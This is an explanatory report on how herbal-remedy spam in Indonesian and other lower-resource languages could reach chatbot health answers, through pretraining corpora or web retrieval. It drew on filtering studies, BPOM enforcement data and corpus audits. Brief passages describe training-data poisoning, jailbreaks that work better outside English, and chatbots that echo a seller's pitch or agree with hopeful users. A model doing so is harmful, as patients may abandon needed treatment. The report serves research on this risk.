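# Health Misinformation Spam in Lower-Resource Languages and the Safety of Multilingual AI Models

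## How a spam page could reach a chatbot's medical answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text on the web. That text includes search spam, pages that sellers write mainly to rank in search engines and sell a product. In some languages, a good deal of this spam promotes dubious remedies, which are products or treatments for a disease that lack good evidence that they work or are safe. These pages may skew the medical advice that chatbots give in those languages.

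In a hypothetical case, a person in Surabaya with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, a standard drug that lowers blood sugar, and keeps seeing advertisements for a herbal capsule. They ask a chatbot, in Indonesian, whether the capsule can replace the drug. The chatbot should answer no and advise them not to stop taking metformin without talking to a doctor, because blood sugar can rise dangerously when treatment stops. The danger is that it answers yes in some form, perhaps repeating the advertisement's wording. People do ask chatbots questions of this kind. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health and medical reasons. There is less data for Indonesia. Pinandhita (2026), in *Gen-Zers turn to AI for mental health support despite validity, privacy risks*,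 reported a survey in which six in ten Gen Z Indonesians had taken personal issues and sensitive topics such as mental health to AI, though this is quite different from asking about metformin.

The advertisement could get into the answer because the model learned from it during training or because the chatbot fetched it from the web when the user asked the question.

### What the model learns from

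Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. Nobody labels the passages as true or false. If Indonesian pages often follow the words for "diabetes medicine" with the name of a capsule, the model becomes more likely to produce that name after those words. Experiments are needed to determine how many such pages it takes to change a finished chatbot's advice.

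The text comes largely from web corpora, which are large collections of web page text. Most of the open ones start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a foundation of the same name has built since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures in the archive, 58% of which yield at least 500 characters of clean text. It also notes that filtered text from the archive goes into the most widely used language models. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

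Raw crawls need a lot of cleaning. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence for a corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages. A blocklist of addresses removes adult sites. A classifier then identifies each document's language, and another program keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. Next, quality filters discard documents for signs such as heavy repetition, odd word lengths or too few lines that end in punctuation. These filters check only the form of a text, so a false claim in tidy prose can pass them. Penedo and colleagues tuned the sequence on nine languages and then checked it on five others, including Indonesian.

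After pretraining, developers teach the model to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, a stage called post-training. A model that learned a sales pitch in pretraining might still learn in post-training to recommend seeing a doctor.

### Where Indonesian stands

A lower-resource language is one with much less usable digital text than English. Researchers use the label loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that mention "low-resource" and found limited consensus on what qualifies, and *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) complains that the term has attached itself even to Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Sizes are more informative. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, give document counts for 419 languages in a corpus that they built from Common Crawl, before and after cleaning:

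| Language | Documents before cleaning | Documents after cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 50% |
| Indonesian | 120.9 million | 38 million | 31% |
| Javanese | 999,500 | 69,500 | 7% |
| Yoruba | 115,000 | 52,100 | 45% |

English has about 47 times as many cleaned documents as Indonesian, and Indonesian has over 700 times as many as Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Javanese, which tens of millions of Indonesians speak, is near Yoruba's end of this range. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) sorts languages into six classes by resources, from 0 to 5, and puts Indonesian in class 3, the "Rising Stars", alongside Ukrainian and Hebrew. Indonesian has nearly 200 million speakers, but it was still poorly represented in language technology research when *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) surveyed the field.

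Document counts are still only a rough guide. In MADLAD-400, Indonesian has almost twice as many cleaned documents as Mandarin Chinese (19.9 million), presumably more because of what Common Crawl reaches and what the cleaning rules keep than because of the size of the Chinese web. The amount of text also doesn't fully determine how well a model handles a language. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that translation quality broadly tracks a language's presence in pretraining data, but Maltese did much better than its tiny share of Common Crawl would predict. *M-GATE* attributes this to the curated translations and steady institutional investment that Maltese receives as an official EU language.

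Spam may well be worst for languages in the middle of this scale, such as Indonesian. Sellers write for large markets, and Indonesian speakers are a very large one. The smallest corpora typically contain other kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues found that 70% of the language-script pairs in FineWeb2 take more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Indonesian has enough text online to include commercial pages, but perhaps not enough good medical text to outweigh them.

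### The training route

The training route can explain a bad answer about the capsule only if five claims are all true. Different kinds of study provide evidence about each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spam for dubious remedies is plentiful in Indonesian | Surveys of online health content, audits of web corpora | Whether model developers kept those pages |
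| The spam survives filtering | Comparisons of a crawl with the filtered corpus | Whether a model learns anything from what survives |
| The model learns from it | Experiments that add false medical text to training data | Whether real spam, at its real share of the text, has the same effect |
| Better text in other languages and post-training do not correct it | Transfer experiments, the same questions in several languages, multilingual safety tests | Which of the two failed, if the answers are bad |
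| It shows in the answers | Tests of health answers, studies of deployed chatbots | Where a bad answer came from |

If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of holding. The claims are probably not independent, but strong evidence for one still does little to support the others. For example, a survey could find herbal spam on half of Indonesian health pages, but it would not show what a model does with that spam.

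Filtering can stop a spam page before it reaches a model's training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from a site running Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense, to see whether they reached FineWeb, the English corpus on which FineWeb2 builds. Common Crawl had captured 53 of the pages. The researchers took two crawls that held 36 of them, searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls, and found one of the pages. That fits the 3% survival rate they measured when they reproduced the filters. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) also lists search-spam boilerplate and ad-like fragments among the content that developers routinely filter out.

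Both findings suggest heavy losses, though 3% is probably too low for a herbal sales page, because the maze produced gibberish and a seller who wants customers writes readable paragraphs. Even the gibberish got through once, with a language score of 0.985 for English. *Anti-AI in the Wild* concludes that developers also need to check whether a text is correct or where it came from. Newer quality filters, which use trained classifiers instead of fixed rules, may be better at spotting a sales pitch. But according to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), existing methods either depend on high-quality text in the target language or have not been tested outside high-resource languages.

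Most experiments on how a model could learn from a spam page come from research on data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change what a model says. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that public comment sections let outsiders add text to crawled pages, so they can do this without owning a website. The capsule seller wants search rankings and is not trying to influence a language model. Any poisoning would be a by-product, less targeted than an attack but possibly far larger in volume.

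Suppose the model does learn the pitch. It has also learned from a great deal of English text about metformin, and some of that knowledge might carry over. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer: the use in one language of knowledge or behaviour that a model learned in another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured it with 2,048 invented facts. They inserted each fact into the training text a set number of times per language (0, 20, 100 or 1,000), trained two-language models from scratch and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They then fitted the line

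accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and took the ratio β_B/β_A as the worth of one foreign exposure relative to one native exposure. Full sharing between languages would give 100%. English and Arabic gave 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. English and Russian gave 1.9% in the smaller model.

Even at those low transfer rates, English text could help the patient in Surabaya because there is so much more of it. If metformin took up the same share of the English and Indonesian documents in MADLAD-400, there would be 47 times as much English text about the drug. At a transfer rate of 2%, that text would have about as much influence on the model as all the Indonesian text on metformin, and at 5.9% nearly three times as much. This is a very rough estimate because it applies a straight-line fit to a learning curve that flattens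 out, and uses rates from languages that, unlike Indonesian, do not share an alphabet with English.

Indonesian shares the Latin alphabet with English, along with medical words such as "diabetes" and "insulin". A common alphabet is not enough. When Gaber and colleagues respelled Arabic in Latin letters, the score stayed at about zero. Sharing improved when matching pieces of text also had the same meaning, as borrowed medical words do. Transfer into Indonesian may therefore be better than into Arabic, but the experiments did not include Indonesian.

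A good answer in Indonesian would not prove that the model had drawn on English knowledge, either. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) separates three explanations for a correct answer in Persian. The model may have transferred the fact from English, met it in Persian text, or picked the answer using shallow cues in the question. When the researchers removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian text and wrote harder wrong options, they saw very little transfer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's sound advice about the capsule may come from a few good Indonesian health sites or from post-training.

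### The retrieval route

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching pages or documents when a question comes in and answering from them. Retrieval gives spam a much shorter path into an answer than training data does. The page has to rank in search results for the patient's question, the chatbot has to fetch it, and the model has to repeat its claim instead of leaving it out. Search spam is designed to rank well, and filters on the training data don't screen pages fetched this way. Even a page published last week, long after the model finished training, can put a false claim in the answer.

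Spam that reaches an answer through search is also easier to trace and block than spam absorbed in pretraining. If the chatbot lists its sources, a patient or researcher can look at the page, but text absorbed in pretraining comes with no source to check. Running the same question with search on and then off helps to tell the two routes apart. Developers can also restrict which sources the system retrieves. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) took its evidence only from the World Health Organization and Nigeria's disease control agency, for 67 claims about five diseases, including cholera and measles. This restriction keeps out sellers' pages, but it also leaves the system with nothing to retrieve about a particular herbal capsule. For such gaps, a developer has to choose between an open search and what the model learned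 in training.

### Wrong, skewed, or failing to refuse

An answer to the diabetes question can fail in different ways, and people often cite studies of one kind of failure as evidence of another.

A chatbot's answer is wrong if it conflicts with the medical evidence in any way, such as by misstating a metformin dose or calling a harmless herb poisonous. *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?* (2026) measured such errors by asking models about medical scans in English and Indonesian, and found a gap of 8% to 25% between the languages, depending on the measure. The errors included flipped yes/no answers and confusion of left with right, which matter in a clinic but do not look like the result of herbal advertising. The Indonesian questions were also translations, and *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, warns that a lower score in another language may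 come from a weaker model, translation errors or both.

A chatbot's answer can be skewed towards a remedy, as a seller would like, without containing a false sentence. "Many people with diabetes take this capsule and feel better" may be true, but it is a dangerous reply to someone about to stop metformin. An accuracy score doesn't show which way answers lean, so a test for skew has to record this, and preferably compare answers to the same question across languages and across heavily and lightly advertised remedies. Skew is the failure that the spam hypothesis predicts, but it could have other causes. Traditional remedies also have sincere defenders who write online, and a chatbot may simply agree with a user who sounds hopeful.

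A failure to refuse happens when a model complies with a harmful request that its developers trained it to turn down, such as writing an advertisement that tells diabetics to throw away their insulin. Prompts that cause this are called jailbreaks, and some work better in languages other than English. The evidence on these failures concerns how far post-training carries across languages. It is only indirectly relevant to spam, because the patient in Surabaya is asking a question that a chatbot should answer, and a model that refuses every harmful request in Indonesian could still repeat the seller's claims in its answer.

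## Health misinformation and search spam in Indonesian and other languages

Spam can skew a model's advice through training only if there is a lot of it. No survey seems to have taken a representative sample of Indonesian health pages and counted how many promote a dubious remedy. The available evidence is indirect and consists of the drug regulator's lists of illegal products, counts of hoaxes by officials and fact-checkers, and a few labelled sets of social media posts. This evidence makes it very likely that there is a lot of dubious health content in Indonesian, but it doesn't show what share of the Indonesian web that content makes up.

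### Jamu and false claims of cure

Jamu is Indonesia's traditional herbal medicine. People buy it fresh from street sellers or as powders and capsules, and much of it is ordinary, such as ginger for a cold. BPOM, the national food and drug authority, registers herbal products in three classes. Plain jamu can rely on a record of traditional use, standardised herbal medicines need laboratory and animal tests, and phytopharmaceuticals need clinical trials. So a page that sells jamu is not necessarily spam, and a chatbot that suggests ginger for nausea is not repeating an advertisement. In UGM's *32 illegal herbal products found*, the pharmacy professor Agung Endro Nugroho stresses that natural medicines are still medicines and people should use them according to medical guidelines and the regulations.

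False claims often start from a plant with a real traditional use. Indonesia's communications ministry has debunked posts claiming that noni fruit completely cures high blood pressure and that a spiced drink can replace dialysis. Many people drink noni juice or spiced drinks without harm, but it is dangerous to promise a complete cure or a replacement for medical treatment. Counting every page that mentions noni and blood pressure would therefore mix harmless pages with dangerous ones.

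Some hoaxes attack herbal products instead. Komdigi's *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2026), a daily report from the same ministry, lists a false claim that Tolak Angin, a popular herbal cold remedy, contains a chemical that damages the stomach. A model that learned this claim would be biased against the remedy, so even with an exact count of herbal misinformation, we would not know whether it biases models for or against herbal products.

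A product's registration, contents and advertising claims are separate matters. A registered capsule can be advertised as a cure, and an unregistered ginger powder may be harmless. BPOM's published findings mostly cover registration and contents, while language models learn from the advertising claims.

### What BPOM has found and removed

BPOM tests herbal products for undeclared drugs. *Daftar 39 Obat Bahan Alam Ilegal yang Mengandung Bahan Kimia* (Hikmatiar, 2026) lists 39 such products from August and September 2026. Of these, 23 carried fake permit numbers and 16 had no registration. Sellers promoted them for male stamina, aches and gout, slimming and weight gain. Harian Jogja's *31 Herbal dan Suplemen Ilegal Ditemukan BPOM, Ini Daftarnya* (2026) covers 31 illegal products from May and June. In it, BPOM's head gives much the same list of claims and adds coughs and itching.

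Kashuri (2025), in *Proactive Risk Governance for Pharmaceutical Adulteration in Traditional Medicines*, matched the claims with the drugs in BPOM's recall documents:

| What the product promises | Undeclared drugs |
|---|---|
| Weight loss | Sibutramine, orlistat, bisacodyl |
| Sexual stamina | Sildenafil, tadalafil, yohimbe, ephedrine |
| Relief of pain or inflammation | Paracetamol, diclofenac, dexamethasone |
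| Energy, general tonic | Fluoxetine, chlorpheniramine, pseudoephedrine |
| Joint or muscle health | Phenylbutazone, diclofenac |

Many of these drugs do what the advertisement promises, at least for a while. A joint capsule containing diclofenac relieves pain, so some of the grateful reviews online are probably sincere. The most recent findings also include glipizide, a diabetes drug. If the capsule in the Surabaya example contained glipizide, the patient's blood sugar would fall, and they might well conclude that the herbs can replace metformin. An honest testimonial from them would add to the online text promoting the capsule, even though they would be taking an unknown dose of a drug that can push blood sugar dangerously low.

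Products sold as cures for diabetes or cancer are not prominent in these lists, but that is weak evidence that such claims are rare. BPOM would find no hidden drug in a capsule of plain leaf powder, even if the seller promised that it cures cancer.

The number of products found depends heavily on how BPOM searches. Kashuri, who works at BPOM, counted 22 herbal products with hidden drugs in 2022, 39 in 2023, 61 in 2024 and only 6 in the first three months of 2025. Kashuri warns that less sampling or better evasion could explain the drop as easily as a cleaner market. Later figures support this caution. VOI's *19 Illegal Herbal Products Withdrawn By BPOM* reports 19 for August 2025, 7 of them from online platforms, and UGM reports at least 32 for October.

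VOI's *BPOM Finds 41 Illegal Herbal Medicines Containing Dangerous Chemical Substances* is more useful because it also gives the number of products tested. BPOM tested 2,923 herbal products, supplements and similar goods in November and December 2025 and found hidden drugs in 41, or 1.4%. The rate was 2.9% in November and 0.5% in December. The difference presumably comes from which products the inspectors picked, because the share of products on the market with hidden drugs can't have fallen that much in a month.

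BPOM also searches for illegal sales online, and here the numbers are much larger. *Analysis of the Role of PSE in Monitoring Drug and Food Circulation* (Putri and Muis, 2026) reports that BPOM found 79,015 links to illegal or dangerous products in the first half of 2025 and 197,725 in the whole year. By the end of the first quarter of 2026, it had removed over 61,000 more (VOI, *BPOM Tightens Digital Surveillance, Circulation of Illegal Drugs Becomes the Spotlight*, 2026).

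BPOM's figure of 197,725 links for 2025 covers everything the agency regulates, including food and cosmetics, so it overstates the amount of herbal spam. All 8,292 links in Antara's *BPOM seeks removal of 8,292 links promoting illegal cosmetics* (2026) advertise cosmetics. Antara's *BPOM 190 tautan kosmetik ilegal di NTT terjaring pada 2024* reports about 320 illegal links in the province of East Nusa Tenggara in 2024, of which 190 were for cosmetics and 67 for natural medicines. If the whole country had the same mix, BPOM's 2025 total would include roughly 41,000 links for herbal products. This is a guess based on one small province, but it is probably closer to the actual number of herbal links than 197,725 is.

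The totals also depend on how thoroughly officials search. In January 2025 the communications ministry said it had removed over 35,000 pieces of content promoting illegal food, medicine and cosmetics since 2018, according to VOI's *Komdigi Removes More Than 35 Thousand Illegal Food, Drug And Cosmetic Content*. BPOM's figure for 2025 alone is more than five times that. Illegal selling probably didn't grow that quickly, so most of the difference probably comes from more searching or a different way of counting. RRI's *BPOM Safeguarding Public Health in E-Commerce Transactions* (2026) describes a further increase in BPOM's online supervision, so the figures may rise again.

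Most of these links may also be irrelevant to pretraining. Of the 35,000 removals, 23,000 were on Meta's platforms, and BPOM's patrols cover marketplaces and social media. Public crawlers such as Common Crawl's collect little from Facebook or Instagram. Sellers may reuse the same text on their own websites, which crawlers can reach, but these figures don't measure how often they do.

### Hoax counts and the Indonesian corpus

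Indonesia's communications ministry identified 1,923 hoaxes in 2024, of which 163, or 8%, were about health, according to Antara's *Kemkomdigi identifikasi 1923 konten hoaks sepanjang 2024*. The share was much higher during the pandemic. *Laporan Pemetaan Hoaks Tahun 2021* (2023), by the Indonesian anti-hoax organisation Mafindo, reports that fact-checkers debunked 1,221 items in 2019 and 2,298 in 2020, and that 788 of the 2020 items were about COVID. According to Mafindo's *Hoaks di Indonesia tahun 2022* (2023), health hoaxes were again the most common type in January and February 2022, when Omicron was spreading, but political hoaxes overtook them in March.

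These counts follow the news, so they probably understate remedy spam. An advertisement for a diabetes capsule can run unchanged for years without giving a fact-checker a reason to write about it. The ministry also lists each hoax once, whether it appears on one page or ten thousand, and doesn't count true pages, so the 8% of debunked rumours can't be converted into a share of the web.

Putri, Budi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Health Misinformation Detection on Indonesian Social Media*, used the ministry's hoax notices to build a labelled corpus that covers more than COVID. They turned 27 notices into search phrases such as "nutmeg AND palpitations" and collected 3,623 matching tweets. Two annotators judged each tweet against the ministry's notice, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers dropped 1,189 tweets that were off topic, duplicated or not in Indonesian,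 and another 82 that the annotators were unsure about. That left 1,590 tweets labelled as misinformation and 762 as true. Agreement between the annotators was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 would be chance and 1 perfect agreement).

Misinformation makes up 68% of the usable tweets because the researchers searched for known hoaxes. The corpus also has very little about remedies. Only 62 of the 2,352 usable tweets, or 2.6%, come from notices about a plant or food remedy:

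| Claim in the ministry's notice | Usable tweets |
|---|---|
| Noni completely cures high blood pressure | 24 |
| Coconut root and egg yolk raise fertility | 18 |
| A spiced drink can replace dialysis | 7 |
| Nutmeg and rock sugar treat palpitations | 7 |
| The pacing plant cures short sight | 3 |
| Crown-of-thorns sap cures toothache instantly | 3 |

These notices describe things people can make at home and name no brands, so they are folk advice rather than sales pages. The dialysis claim could still do as much harm as the capsule seller's pitch. COVID and HIV account for 70% of the usable tweets.

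Putri and colleagues also trained classifiers on the corpus. The best was IndoBERT, a language model built for Indonesian, which labelled 87% of the test tweets correctly. But all 470 test tweets were about COVID or HIV, so the experiment does not show how well the classifier would recognise a false claim about a remedy.

### How search spam makes money

Spammers take phrases that people type into search engines, such as the Indonesian for "most effective diabetes medicine", and publish a page for each one. Many of these keyword pages use a template in which only the disease or the city changes. The spammers then buy or build links to the pages, because search engines treat links as a sign of quality.

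Some spammers sell their own capsules. Others are affiliates, who send buyers to a seller through a tracked link and earn a commission on each sale. An affiliate never meets the patient and earns nothing from a reader who decides to see a doctor first, so the incentive is to make the boldest claim that will get a sale. A page's profit is roughly

profit = visits × share of visitors who buy × commission − cost of the page

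In an invented example, a capsule costs Rp200,000 and the affiliate keeps 10%. If one visitor in 200 buys, each visit earns the affiliate Rp100 on average, and a page that cost Rp5,000 to make recovers that cost after 50 visits. Because a page needs so few visits, a spammer might publish thousands of them, including pages for questions that few people ask. In a language with few readers online, even 50 visits may be hard to get, but language models lower the cost of a page, so spam in smaller languages could become profitable.

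Good figures on what Indonesian herbal marketers earn are hard to find. BPOM estimated that its takedowns of illegal sales links in 2025 could have prevented Rp49.82 trillion in economic losses, according to Antara's *BPOM supervision generates Rp50.8 trillion economic impact in 2025* (2026). Across 197,725 links, that is about Rp250 million (roughly US$15,000) each, which seems far too much for a typical capsule listing. The figure is also an estimate of losses avoided, not of sellers' income.

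Spammers can also break into a neglected government or university website, often through outdated software, and plant their own pages on it. Search engines already rate the site as trustworthy, so the planted pages can rank sooner than pages on a new domain would. A visitor who clicks on one usually ends up on the seller's site. The planted page may give search engines quite different text from what visitors see, and a crawler collecting training data may pick up the search engine version.

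Gambling is the best-documented kind of spam in Indonesia, where promoters have widely used hijacked sites. Kamdan, Anugrah and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Analysis of IndoBERT for Detection of Online Gambling Promotion*, labelled 2,315 Indonesian YouTube comments, of which 1,170 promoted online gambling and 1,145 did not. The near-even split is useful for training a classifier but doesn't show how common such comments are on YouTube. The spammers used referral links and disguised brand names with odd characters, such as the Cyrillic letter Я in place of R. IndoBERT still classified 98% of the comments correctly.

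Gambling spam makes it more plausible that herbal sellers could flood the Indonesian web, because the tools and skills already exist. But online gambling is illegal in Indonesia, so its promoters can't simply advertise on mainstream marketplaces. Herbal sellers often can, so they have less need to break into university websites. Health spam is probably also harder to detect. A gambling comment contains a brand name and a promise of winnings, while a page selling herbal capsules may look like an ordinary article about blood sugar until the last paragraph. Gambling pages also make no medical claims, so even an enormous amount of gambling text in a web corpus would not by itself make a model more likely to recommend a herbal remedy.

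### Bangla and comparisons between languages

Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, has more than 200 million speakers, so it should attract sellers for the same reasons as Indonesian. In *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) set out to create a Bangla dataset of health misinformation, which had been lacking. They began with 739 English-language videos about mental health from YouTube and BitChute and kept 286 after removing those with very short transcripts. They then machine-translated the transcripts into Bangla and had two native speakers correct the translations and a health expert mark the claims and the misinformation.

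The dataset therefore presents English-language misinformation in Bangla. It can test whether a model recognises a false claim in Bangla, but it contains nothing written by Bangla-speaking sellers. The test results are also mixed. Farid and colleagues scored small language models by F1, which combines the share of a model's selected items that were correct with the share of all correct items that it found. Llama 3.1 scored 34 in English and 23 in Bangla, Qwen3-8B scored about 56 in both, and Phi-4 scored 42 in English and 64 in Bangla. Phi-4's higher score in Bangla is hard to explain if models simply know too little of the language.

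Findings from one language may not apply to another. Farid and colleagues describe earlier work where misinformation detectors transferred well between Arabic and Chinese, where both datasets were about COVID, but badly between English and Polish, even though English and Polish are more closely related than Arabic and Chinese. The topic seems to matter more than the language family. If so, data on COVID rumours in any language will be a poor guide to capsule advertisements in Indonesian. Farid and colleagues also cite a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, of which 72% used only English text and only two covered several languages.

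A few older studies rated health web pages on the same topic in more than one language. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites three of them to support the claim that health content in languages other than English is often of lower quality. One, from 2004, compared English and German pages on breast cancer. The later two covered gynaecological cancer and thoracic surgery, and the newest is from 2017. If German pages lag behind English ones, Indonesian pages may lag further, but this is a weak inference. Hospitals and charities write much of the online material on cancer surgery, and few capsule sellers compete for those searches. A page can also be rated low because it names no author or gives no references, even if it sells nothing.

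A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could enter 100 common questions, such as whether a herb can replace metformin, into a search engine in Indonesian, Bangla and English, and save the first 20 results each time. Pharmacists would then mark which of the 6,000 pages sell a product and which make a false claim. This would measure what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, but not what is in a model's pretraining data, because crawlers also collect pages that rank too low for anyone to see.

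## What audits of web text found, language by language

To audit a web corpus, researchers draw a random sample, read it and label what they see. Four large multilingual audits found that corpora for the smallest languages are often badly broken, while text in the biggest languages is nearly always in the right language. The audits provide much less evidence about herbal spam because none had a label for false medical claims. The most direct evidence of spam in an Indonesian corpus comes from a count of common phrases and concerns gambling.

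### Wrong languages and broken text

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 corpora, each of which was one language's part of one of five public datasets. Later researchers copied their method. Fifty-one volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, labelled up to 100 random lines per corpus. Lines ranged from a single word to a short paragraph. When no volunteer knew the language, one of them used dictionaries and web searches to make an educated guess.

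| Label | What the volunteer saw | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentence | A sentence or long fragment in the right language | Yes |
| Short phrase | One or a few words, or the same few words repeated | Yes |
| Boilerplate | Automatic or formulaic text | Yes |
| Wrong translation | Two sentences that should match but don't (translation datasets only) | No |
| Wrong language | Real text in some other language | No |
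| Not language | Codes, garbled characters or a bare name | No |

Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately defined "correct" loosely because they wanted an upper limit on quality. An Indonesian page that repeats "diabetes medicine Surabaya, diabetes medicine Bandung" would count as correct, labeled as short phrases or boilerplate. The team also noted that their labels had no category for text that is in the right language but reads unnaturally.

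Fifteen of the 205 audited corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and 87 were less than half correct. In the mC4 dataset, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Javanese and Sundanese, two of Indonesia's largest regional languages, were among the worst. In CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, 5% of the Javanese lines were correct and 60% were not language at all.

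Researchers built mC4 from Common Crawl and trained the language model mT5 on it. On average, 72% of mC4 is correct if every audited language counts equally, and 93% if each counts in proportion to its size.

Both can be true. Suppose a dataset has 90 English lines, all correct, and 10 lines in a small language, 2 of them correct. The average of the two languages' scores is 60%, but 92% of the lines are correct. In mC4, English supplies 36% of the sentences, and the eight largest languages, all European, supply over 63%. All eight have near-perfect scores, which keeps the overall share of correct sentences high despite lower scores in smaller languages. The 72% may also underestimate the score of the average mC4 language, because the volunteers deliberately included the smallest ones.

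A developer who samples from the whole dataset will mostly see good text, but someone who needs a Shona chatbot should care only about the score for Shona. Indonesian ranks 13th among the 419 languages of MADLAD-400 by the amount of cleaned text. Kreutzer and colleagues found that larger corpora in mC4 tended to have better text, with a rank correlation of 0.66 (1 would mean that the order by size and the order by quality match exactly). Indonesian therefore probably does well on a test of this kind. But such a test does not protect the diabetes patient in Surabaya, because a fluent herbal advertisement is also correct Indonesian.

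### Bible text in the smallest corpora

Kudugunta and colleagues audited their own data while building MADLAD-400, looking at 20 documents in each of 498 languages. Two of them split the work, partly by which scripts they could read, though they didn't speak most of the languages. They kept a corpus if it was mostly plausible text in the right language, wrote a note if the noise looked filterable, and marked the corpus for removal if the noise looked hopeless. They eventually dropped 79 languages.

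The auditors remarked most often on religious text. They noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages and text from Jehovah's Witnesses in 37. They complained about general noise in 28 languages, boilerplate in 15 and pornography in 10. They noted Bible text in several of Indonesia's smaller languages, including Acehnese, Balinese and Simalungun Batak. For Betawi, spoken in and around Jakarta, the auditor found mostly blogs and couldn't tell whether they were in standard Indonesian.

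Later corpora have the same religious slant. HPLT is a European academic project that builds corpora from two web archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of documents in each language that came from biblical websites. The share was over half in as many as 25 languages, many of them African. It was 98% for Kamba, a language of Kenya, and rounded to 100% for Bemba, a language of Zambia.

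Herbal spam is unlikely to be the main problem for health answers in Bemba, because a corpus made up almost entirely of biblical pages contains very little medical text of any kind. A model that gives sensible medical advice in Bemba must have learned it mostly from other languages or in post-training.

Corpora for some small languages could still pick up spam from a larger neighbouring language. Oepen and colleagues ran a language detector on each corpus, segment by segment. It labelled only 3% of the segments in the corpus for Minangkabau, a language of West Sumatra, as Minangkabau and 59% as Indonesian. The detector may confuse two such similar languages, but if it is roughly right, a developer who adds this corpus to serve Minangkabau speakers is mostly adding more Indonesian web text, along with any spam in it.

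### Why Indonesian lost more documents than English

Cleaning removed 69% of the Indonesian documents in MADLAD-400 and 50% of the English ones. The cleaning rules did not target spam, so the difference does not show that the Indonesian web has more of it.

Kudugunta and colleagues counted a sentence as questionable if it had any of these features:

- its language differed from that of the whole document
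- more than half of its words began with a capital letter
- it had fewer than 20 or more than 500 characters
- over a fifth of its characters were digits or certain symbols
- it matched a list of suspicious strings, such as placeholder text

They then removed every document that had fewer than five sentences or in which more than 20% of the sentences were questionable. These filters would probably remove a clinic's price list but keep a well-written article that recommends a herbal capsule.

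Losses in other languages also show that the rules measure something else:

| Language | Documents before cleaning | Documents after cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 23.3 million | 21.8 million | 94% |
| Thai | 19 million | 17.4 million | 92% |
| Vietnamese | 92.8 million | 55 million | 59% |
| English | 3.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 50% |
| Indonesian | 120.9 million | 38 million | 31% |
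| Arabic | 67.6 million | 12.4 million | 18% |
| Malay | 14.1 million | 2.3 million | 16% |

Differences in script and errors in language detection are a more plausible explanation than spam for these losses, which ranged from almost none for Japanese to five-sixths for Malay. Thai and Japanese scripts have no capital letters, so the capital-letter rule hardly ever applies to them, and language detectors rarely mistake either language for another. Malay and Indonesian are so alike that a detector will often label single sentences in one as the other, which counts against the document under the first rule. Spoken varieties of Arabic may cause similar trouble. These explanations are guesses, since the published counts don't show which rule removed which document.

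Cleaning could even raise the share of spam. Suppose 1% of the Indonesian documents, or about 1.2 million, were fluent herbal advertisements before cleaning, and the rules removed none of them. They would then make up about 3% of the 38 million documents that remained.

### Keyword lists and other unnatural text

The HPLT project's inspections came closer to measuring search spam. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) inspected version 2.0 of the corpus in 22 languages. Native or fluent speakers read 200 documents per language, or 600 for Russian, and marked those that were mostly in the wrong language or looked pornographic or "unnatural". The instructions gave word lists for search engines and pages that are mostly boilerplate as examples of unnatural text.

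For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 23 languages with between 50 and 1,000 documents each. They added very obvious machine translation to the examples of unnatural text and gave a separate label to leftover menus, cut-off text and similar debris. Neither inspection included Indonesian. The results for some of the languages in both inspections vary widely:

| Language | Unnatural text in HPLT 2.0 (95% range) | 95% range in HPLT 3.0 |
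|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 28% (22–35%) | 2–8% |
| Chinese | 25% (18–31%) | 2–8% |
| Iranian Persian | 25% (18–31%) | 8–15% |
| English | 13% (8–18%) | 0–5% |
| Czech | 9% (4–13%) | 24–30% |
| German | 2% | 5–13% |

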